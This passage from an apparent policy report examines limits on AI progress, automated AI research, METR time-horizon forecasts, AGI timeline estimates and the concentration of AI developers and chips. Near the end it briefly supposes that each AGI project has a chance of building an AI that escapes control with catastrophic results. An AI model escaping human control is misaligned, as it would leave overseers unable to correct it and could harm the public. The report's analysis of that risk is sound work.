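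**Capital** growth is harder to sustain. A $10 billion budget that tripled every year would reach $2.4 trillion after five years, roughly the annual output of Italy. AI developers' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, which helps, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors still fund most of the developers' spending. That funding could fall quickly if investors changed their minds. A drop in revenue growth to, for example, 50% a year would be a clear warning that investment might slow.

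**Data** is the only input with an estimated date for when it could limit progress. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers have responded with synthetic data, which models generate, and with reinforcement learning on problems a computer can check. Both work well for mathematics and programming, but it is much less clear that they can replace human examples in fields where a computer can't check the result.

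Shortages of capital and of data for this kind of work therefore seem the most likely to limit progress before 2031. Either would probably slow progress without stopping it. But if the missing data is about judgement and casework, models might keep getting better at mathematics while a clerk in a benefits office noticed little change.

### When AI does the AI research

All these limits assume that people keep doing most of the research, and that has started to change. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged into its products and tools, and OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Willison (2026)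 describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars in late August. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, expects AI to take over the whole research process, and calls this a reluctant view.

These figures mostly measure activity, and a company can generate a lot more code without learning much more about how to build AI. Reports by the people doing the work are also unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is still a good reason for caution about self-reported gains.

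If AI does speed up AI research, better models will find better algorithms, which will make still better models. Whether this feedback loop can keep accelerating without more people or chips depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, since the easy ones are found first. In recent years, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. If that relationship holds, effort has to double every time efficiency doubles just to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

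A doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 ECI points. To sustain itself, the loop therefore needs those 4.5 points to double the effective research effort, which works out at about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort, and their ratio is about 1. The term $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the 6.5 from the start of the section. The term $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Below that value, each round of improvement yields too little to keep up the pace, and the acceleration fades.

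One estimate of the actual figure compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early coding tools gave no clear benefit, whereas Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is less than 15%.

### How far to trust the 9%

The calculation is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. The fourfold gain comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It covers only the part of research that people do. If human labour accounts for about a third of research effort and the rest is mostly compute, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by only about 3% per point.

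Correcting other errors could raise the estimate. An average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and the benefits seem to have come late. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last six points, each would account for a 26% gain, well over the threshold. The threshold may also be lower. Anson Ho of Epoch estimated in 2026 that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every part of training is included. That would reduce the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. The tenfold figure may be too high, because together with the growth in compute it would imply a rise of about 25 ECI points a year, while the top score has risen by about 15 a year.

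In a METR note (2026), two researchers who worked on the paper say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This leaves a buyer in a strange position, with a best estimate below the threshold and very little reason to trust it.

### What full automation would change

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI could do all of the research. Doubling efficiency would then let the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers, but they calculate that one frontier developer's current compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems.

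Progress would then speed up if the return to research effort, which they call $r$ and which is essentially the ratio $g_A/g_R$, stayed above 1. The estimates they rely on, from three areas of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. At these values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. But Cunningham and colleagues, publishing in the same month, put the ratio at about 1, where the pace would stay constant.

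Compute for experiments may be the most serious obstacle, because even a million AI researchers would still have to test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. It might be possible if small experiments reliably predicted what happens at large scale, but nobody has shown whether they do.

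Work that only people can do is another constraint. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole project would go only ten times faster. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic reports its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Such delays give companies a strong reason to remove people from the process, so the constraint may not last.

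The time each cycle of improvement takes also limits growth, even with unlimited researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and only 5% of the research in other sectors. Higher output funded more research, and growth became infinite within six years. But Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this kind of growth can't happen unless the time per cycle shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model faster, but they can't keep shortening the cycle forever. Under Ord's analysis, growth could still be faster than exponential, which would be enough to disrupt a five-year contract.

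In the most direct experiment so far, METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model, in a public contest where people had already made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions, with a budget of up to $10,000 each, enough to buy a speed-up of about 4% from human experts. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly, and its owner may mistake that early pace for a lasting one. The experiment predates the release of GPT-6 Astra, so someone should repeat it.

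One newer estimate, however, suggests that the loop is having some effect. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, probably with some help from AI. This doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself, because more compute or better human ideas could also raise the rate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show that fast progress can occur without a self-amplifying loop, and that such a loop can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

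A better test would hold people and chips fixed and check whether each new model makes the next improvement come sooner. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't know how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents, and there are no public data on spending on agents. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research and almost entirely dependent on what companies choose to release. A government about to sign a large contract with one of these companies could ask for these budget figures as a condition.

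## Estimating when AGI might arrive

Forecasters have to estimate when AGI might arrive without seeing AI companies' research budgets. They can ask experts, extend a trend, calculate how much computing power AGI would need, or build a model of AI research. Each method relies on an assumption nobody can check yet, and the estimates range from 2027 to well past 2050.

### Asking experts

Survey teams ask people how likely a milestone is by a given year, or in which year it becomes 50% likely, and usually publish the median answer. In 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed thousands of published AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better or more cheaply than people. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports median answers of a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047.

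Surveys like this rest on the doubtful assumption that people who build AI are good at predicting it. The respondents' forecasts were inconsistent. They gave AI about a 25% chance of being able to do every task by 2033, but only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job, which is one of those tasks. Respondents have also underestimated the speed of progress. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code by about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer. Surveys still show how widely informed opinion varies, and a sample of thousands gives less weight to people with a product to sell.

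### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters who extrapolate trends need a quantity that has grown steadily for years. They usually use METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR starts with software and research tasks from three collections. SWAA contains very short tasks, HCAST mostly has tasks of minutes or hours, and RE-Bench has a few day-long problems in machine-learning research. People with relevant expertise do the tasks while METR times them. A model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate:

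$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $b$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success (even odds) and 3 hours at 80% (4 to 1), and that each doubling of task length halves its odds of success. Its horizon would then be only about 38 minutes at 95% (19 to 1) and about 7 minutes at 99% (99 to 1). The same model therefore has a horizon of half a day or of a few minutes, depending on how many failures its user can accept. A benefits office would most want the figures for 95% and 99%, but Marcus, who calls 50% a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that there are no data at those levels.

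The 12 hours are a skilled person's working time, and the model may finish much faster.

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 could complete 4-minute tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

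### Where METR's tasks run out

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the tasks in the original suite took people between one second and 16 hours. When a model can do most of them, the results only loosely constrain the curve used to estimate its time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long they would take a person. The two ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, so at four months a doubling, the starting point alone makes any extrapolated date uncertain by more than a year.

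The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about 2 minutes. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is five to seven doublings, which puts screen-based work roughly two years behind programming even at the fast pace. The delay matters to a benefits office, for example, if its old software can only be used by clicking through forms.

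Even the software tasks are unusually tidy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR itself concedes: a computer must be able to score every answer, the model never has to work with other agents, and mistakes rarely have consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small group of people drawn largely from its own circle, which METR has been less open about. If those people were unusually slow or fast, every time horizon would be wrong by the same factor, and the doubling time would still be correct. If the error grew with task length, the doubling time would be wrong too.

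METR has since replaced part of the suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The article doesn't give the success rate, so its one-week figure can't be added to the series measured at 80% success.

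### Extending the trend

The latest value with a known 80% success rate is the 3.1 hours that METR published in May 2026. The number of doublings from there to a task of length $L$ is

$$n = \log_2\frac{L}{3.1}$$

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 5.75 doublings away. That would take 23 months at four months per doubling, until April 2028, or 40 months at seven months per doubling, until September 2029. A year of work, 2,000 hours, is 9.3 doublings away, which gives June 2029 or October 2031 at the same two rates.

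If METR's new figure of a week means 40 hours at 50% success, the projected dates are much earlier. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, and assuming that task length doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach 50% success on month-long tasks in about April 2027 and on year-long tasks in about May 2028.

Reaching either task length is not the same as reaching AGI. A model that completes month-long programming jobs four times out of five could still be poor at deciding a disputed claim. And since a person can do a year's work as a chain of shorter tasks, a model with a much shorter horizon might be able to do the same if it noticed its mistakes along the way.

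The weakest assumption is that the doubling time will stay the same, because it has already changed once, from about seven months to about four. Part of the recent pace probably came from reinforcement learning. Developers could multiply their spending on it quickly while it was a small share of training compute, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large share. AI that speeds up research could instead shorten the doubling time.

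### Naam's objection from real work

OpenAI has begun to publish how often its agents succeed at the company's own research tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve finished models.

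In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% success horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The METR horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, overestimates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

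Part of this gap was expected. METR times generally skilled people, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Even a full factor of ten would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. The figures of 33 and 41 are also rough, because Naam compares adjusted company data with a horizon inferred from another index.

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the charts predict. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Fitting METR's type of curve to them, using the midpoint of each range of task lengths, gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which supports him. But the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours in the same period, doubling every five months. Two points are weak evidence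 of a trend, but they suggest that agents have become much better at long tasks they used to fail and only slightly more reliable on short ones.

Starting from Naam's 16 minutes moves the extrapolated dates by one and a half to two and a half years:

| Starting point at 80% success | Month-long task | Year-long task |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests: 3.1 hours, May 2026 | April 2028 to September 2029 | June 2029 to October 2031 |
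| OpenAI's own work: 16 minutes, October 2026 | November 2029 to March 2032 | early 2031 to April 2034 |

The earlier date in each cell assumes that the horizon doubles every four months, and the later one every seven. If the 80% horizon on real work keeps growing as slowly as it did between March and October, it would not reach even the month-long task until about 2041.

METR's own November results support part of Naam's case. Its researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

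### Calculating the compute that AGI needs

Before METR's chart, the best-known forecasts were based on compute. In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. "TAI" is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how many computing operations it would take to train such a system and how quickly better algorithms would reduce that number. Then she projected how many operations a developer could afford each year as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. The forecast is the first year in which a developer could afford enough operations to train the system.

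Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation would be required. Her low estimate was the computation a brain performs in 30 years of life. If a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, then 30 years, or about $10^9$ seconds, take about $10^{24}$ operations. Her high estimate was the roughly $10^{41}$ operations performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Her estimates for neural networks of roughly the brain's size fell between the two. She assigned probabilities across all of these estimates and arrived at a median date of around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later.

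The method's weakest assumption is that a brain, or evolution, is a good guide to what a very different learning process needs. Training a network of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens already uses six times the compute of the human-lifetime anchor, and few people think that is enough for AGI. The choice of anchor can also shift the forecast by about 15 years. The lowest and highest anchors are 17 factors of ten apart, and effective compute grows slightly more than tenfold a year if training compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold.

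### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project also bases its forecasts on compute, adjusted for better algorithms, but it models how AI speeds up AI research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group has tried estimating the compute this requires from the time horizon, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from revenue.

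Forecasts based on the time horizon depend on a judgement about how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months. The group has since said that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

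By August the group preferred the coding speed-up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version with three inputs:

$$T = d \times \log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Here $u$ is today's speed-up, $U$ is the speed-up at which the Automated Coder arrives, and $d$ is the doubling time. The formula subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1 means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of 2 today, 20 when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling every five months. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

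Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the forecast by less than four months. Today's speed-up matters much more, and nobody knows it well. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The forecast moves to spring 2030 if today's speed-up is 1.04, and to mid-2027 if it is 4 and doubles every 3.6 months, a rate the staff surveys might support.

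Revenue shows what customers will pay for, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company can get. All three ways of setting the figure gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three. Their August forecasts also differed a lot, with median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, who thought there was a 10% chance it would come after October 2070.

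### The revision of November 2026

Three months later the group's dates moved sharply, largely because METR, which had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

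In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this figure to forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. AI reaches this milestone when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

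Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4%. The group therefore kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, and in these the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the dates later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

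Filtering a model like this is reasonable if the new observation is sound, but if it isn't, the method selects the histories that the authors had thought least likely. Outsiders can't judge the observation well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also warns that its index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present pace look faster by comparison.

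Sources also disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in compute doesn't explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, the 1.7 is too high and the case for 2027 is weaker. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi accepts that dates should move closer but still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many forecasters are making a change they should have made months earlier.

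### Current dates and what they refer to

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also shortened his forecast. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away (roughly 2030–2035), in May 2026 he suggested about 2030, and in October he said two to three years (2028–2029), according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Free Press Journal (2026) notes that other outlets give different figures for his earlier estimates. Hassabis acknowledged that he had meant some of his urgent language to make governments take the subject seriously. He sets a high standard for AGI, proposing to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

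| Forecaster and date | What has to exist | Forecast | Condition or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | No probability given |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can replace all of a company's human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No deliberate slowdown |
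| Metaculus, February 2026 | One system that passes four tests, including robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | Forecasters choose to take part |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI better or cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Automation of all occupations | 20% by 2079 | Same survey as the row above |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | AI better than a strong professional at most tasks in every desk job, at limited cost | About 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 | Most of the panel must agree |

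Forecasts differ partly because people define AGI differently. The clearest evidence comes from people who forecast more than one milestone, such as the AI Impacts respondents, who placed "tasks" and "occupations" decades apart. The gap between milestones can also be small. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, and he gave the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

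But forecasts also differ widely when the definition stays the same. 80,000 Hours compares three groups that used Metaculus's definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, the forecasting team Samotsvety, which knew more about AI than the superforecasters, gave about 28% by 2030. In February 2026, the Metaculus crowd gave 25% by 2029. The release of ChatGPT between the first two forecasts accounts for some of the difference.

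Different definitions can't explain the widest disagreement in the table either. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, while LEAP's medians imply about a 20% chance of meeting an easier standard by 2039. The AI Futures figure leaves out the chance of a deliberate slowdown, but even if that chance were 40% and a slowdown always prevented the milestone, the range would still be 21–39%. LEAP's panelists also answered before METR's report on Anthropic, and their next answers will show how much it changes their minds.

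## Estimating how concentrated AI development will become

Even if the government knew the exact date of AGI, it wouldn't know how many suppliers it could buy from or who could cut them off. That depends on four things that can concentrate separately: frontier developers, the countries they work in, the supply of chips and computing power, and legal control over who may train a frontier model. A dozen developers could compete fiercely while all relying on one chip factory. One government could also gain the power to stop every developer, even if none of them merged.

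### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

$$\mathrm{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. Four developers with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, their combined 30% contributes 900 instead of 500, and the index rises to 3,400. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 3.3 before this merger and 2.9 after it. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

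The index is calculated from shares, but developers' shares of revenue are hard to measure. Developers earn money directly from apps, access to models, government and business contracts, and licences, and indirectly through cloud services and advertising, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. People outside Google cannot easily tell how much of its advertising income comes from its models. A simpler measure for developers is the number within five ECI points of the leader.

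| What can concentrate | Measure | What a buyer loses as it concentrates |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Number within five ECI points of the leader | Bargaining power |
| Countries | Each country's share of AI computing power | Protection from one government's decisions |
| Chips and computing power | HHI of ownership, chip design and manufacture | Protection from a breakdown that hits every supplier |
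| Legal control | Number of organisations that can start a frontier training run without anyone's permission | Somewhere else to go after a refusal |

At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, five ECI points represent four months of progress. The first measure is therefore strict enough to exclude a developer a year behind the leader.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds around 25% of the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed. These figures put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for ownership between 1,150 and 1,800, depending on how the other four companies divide their 46%.

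Concentration is higher further back in the supply chain. Stanford University's AI institute reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total AI computing power (Stanford HAI, 2026). That share alone adds more than 3,600 to the index for chip design. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, so the index for chip manufacturing is close to 10,000. A government that split its contract among three developers would still depend on TSMC for all three.

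Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all the chips they use, Epoch AI reports, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and from Google, which is also its competitor. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI developers at Google and Meta probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. A new developer with enough money could therefore still rent a lot of capacity. That may get harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the world as a whole. New chips also go mostly to a few buyers. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue.

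China's share of AI computing power depends heavily on how it is measured. In May 2025, clusters in China accounted for 15% of the performance of the world's large chip clusters, and those in the United States for about three quarters, according to Epoch AI. But Chinese companies owned only a little over 5% of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data and estimates their share of electricity use at about 11%. Chinese companies' chips must therefore use roughly twice as much electricity per unit of computing as the world average.

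The same forecast puts China at about 15% in 2031, Europe at 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States at 11%, which leaves the United States about 69%. The figure for China looks high. Epoch expects the Chinese chipmaker Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department also tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China's own chips are "probably many years behind", though he has an obvious interest in presenting the restrictions as a success. Epoch finds trade data consistent with more than 3 billion dollars' worth of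 chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. China could also still reach 15% if its share is measured by electricity and it builds enough inefficient data centres.

### Why the frontier can narrow while capability spreads

Rising training costs should reduce the number of AI developers only if they grow faster than revenue. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argue that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second project can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its costs. By the same reasoning, revenue of 300 billion dollars and training costs of 60 billion leave room for five projects. The actual number would probably be lower, because competition would reduce prices and therefore total revenue. Developers' revenue has lately tripled each year, so training costs would have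 to more than triple each year before they alone were a reason to expect fewer developers.

User data may favour the leading developer. When a clerk corrects a letter drafted by a model, the correction shows where the model went wrong, and the developer with the most customers could collect the most corrections. Many businesses and governments forbid developers to train on their data, which limits this advantage.

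Automated research could give the leading developer a much larger lead, since the developer with the best model would also improve fastest. That developer might also keep the model to itself. Many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. A company can use an unreleased model in its own research while competitors can't buy access to it or learn from its answers.

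Hadshar and Davidson suggest forcing the leading developer to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as raw compute, grows slightly more than tenfold a year, so buyers would stay within about a year of the leader.

Safety and security rules can also protect large companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Anthropic's proposals "regulatory capture" because big labs can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't. The Russian business site Incrussia (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have made a similar objection to a standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's budget. An audit costing 50 million dollars would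 be less than 0.1% of a 60-billion-dollar training budget but half the budget of a company with 100 million. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter.

Other forces work against concentration. Methods spread when researchers publish or change jobs, and when developers train on a competitor's output. Better data can also make up for a model's smaller size. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, because its developers chose and cleaned the training data more carefully. States also sometimes fund a competitor that private investors wouldn't. France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom backed Airbus partly because they didn't want an American monopoly on jet airliners. Airbus now has most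 of the market, but that took decades, and the government's contract ends in 2031.

Concentration at the frontier and the spread of capability can happen together. Suppose frontier spending triples every year while the cost of reaching any fixed capability falls to a third. The leader spends $S$ on a model. A year later a follower can match that model for $S/3$, but by then the leader is spending $3S$, so the follower pays a ninth of what the leader pays. A follower $L$ years behind pays

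$$\frac{\text{follower's cost}}{\text{leader's cost}} = 9^{-L}$$

A lag of four months, the most that the five-point measure allows, costs about half the leader's budget. If the leader spends 9 billion dollars on training in 2027, the costs develop like this:

| | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | $9 billion | $81 billion | $729 billion |
| Staying one year behind | $1 billion | $9 billion | $81 billion |
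| Matching the 2027 frontier | $9 billion | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |

By 2031 a modest company could build a model as capable as the best one from 2027, but very few companies could afford to stay within a year of the leader. A benefits office that needs only 2027-level ability to sort letters would probably have plenty of suppliers, while a security agency that needs the best model available might have two.

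The 729 billion may be more than any developer can finance. If spending only doubled each year, the leader would pay 144 billion in 2031 and a follower one year behind would pay 24 billion, so more developers could stay close. The calculation also assumes that followers can buy chips and learn the leader's methods, which export controls and secrecy can prevent.

### Whether the West should have one project

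Some people want governments to merge Western AGI projects or close all but one. Hadshar and Davidson compare this with keeping several projects. They find the effect very unclear, but conclude that a single project is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power.

A single project would end the race between Western companies, which might give its staff more time to test each model. It could also pool the West's chips and extend the lead over China, leaving room to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by centralising too, and a project founded to beat China would be politically hard to pause. Competing companies also have some reason to examine one another's models and publish safety research. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to worsen the US–China race, though they aren't confident.

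The effect of concentration on security is just as hard to judge. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and probably more money to protect them, but it would attract more serious attacks. With several projects, a thief needs to break into only the least secure one that has what he wants. Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could provide strong security for all of them or require them to have it.

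They see the clearest difference in power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial need to sell its best models. It would probably also work more closely with the US government. Its founders could build in checks and balances, but leaders without competitors could later abandon them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, shows how weak oversight of a secret programme can be, since Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president.

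The analysis gives less attention to an argument for having fewer projects, which is that each one is a separate chance of disaster. If every project had a 5% chance of building an AI that escaped control with catastrophic results, five independent projects would have a combined chance of

$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

Real projects aren't independent. They use similar methods and could all share one flaw, so the difference would be smaller. Still, someone who thinks AI is likely to escape control should weigh this heavily. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and they recognise that a higher figure could change their conclusion.

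Events have also weakened their premise that it is "pretty feasible" to regulate the harmful effects of racing between companies. The heads of the leading companies asked for oversight in September 2026, and eleven weeks later, according to Axios, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. But a government that can't regulate several companies may also be unable to run a single project well.

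### An international version

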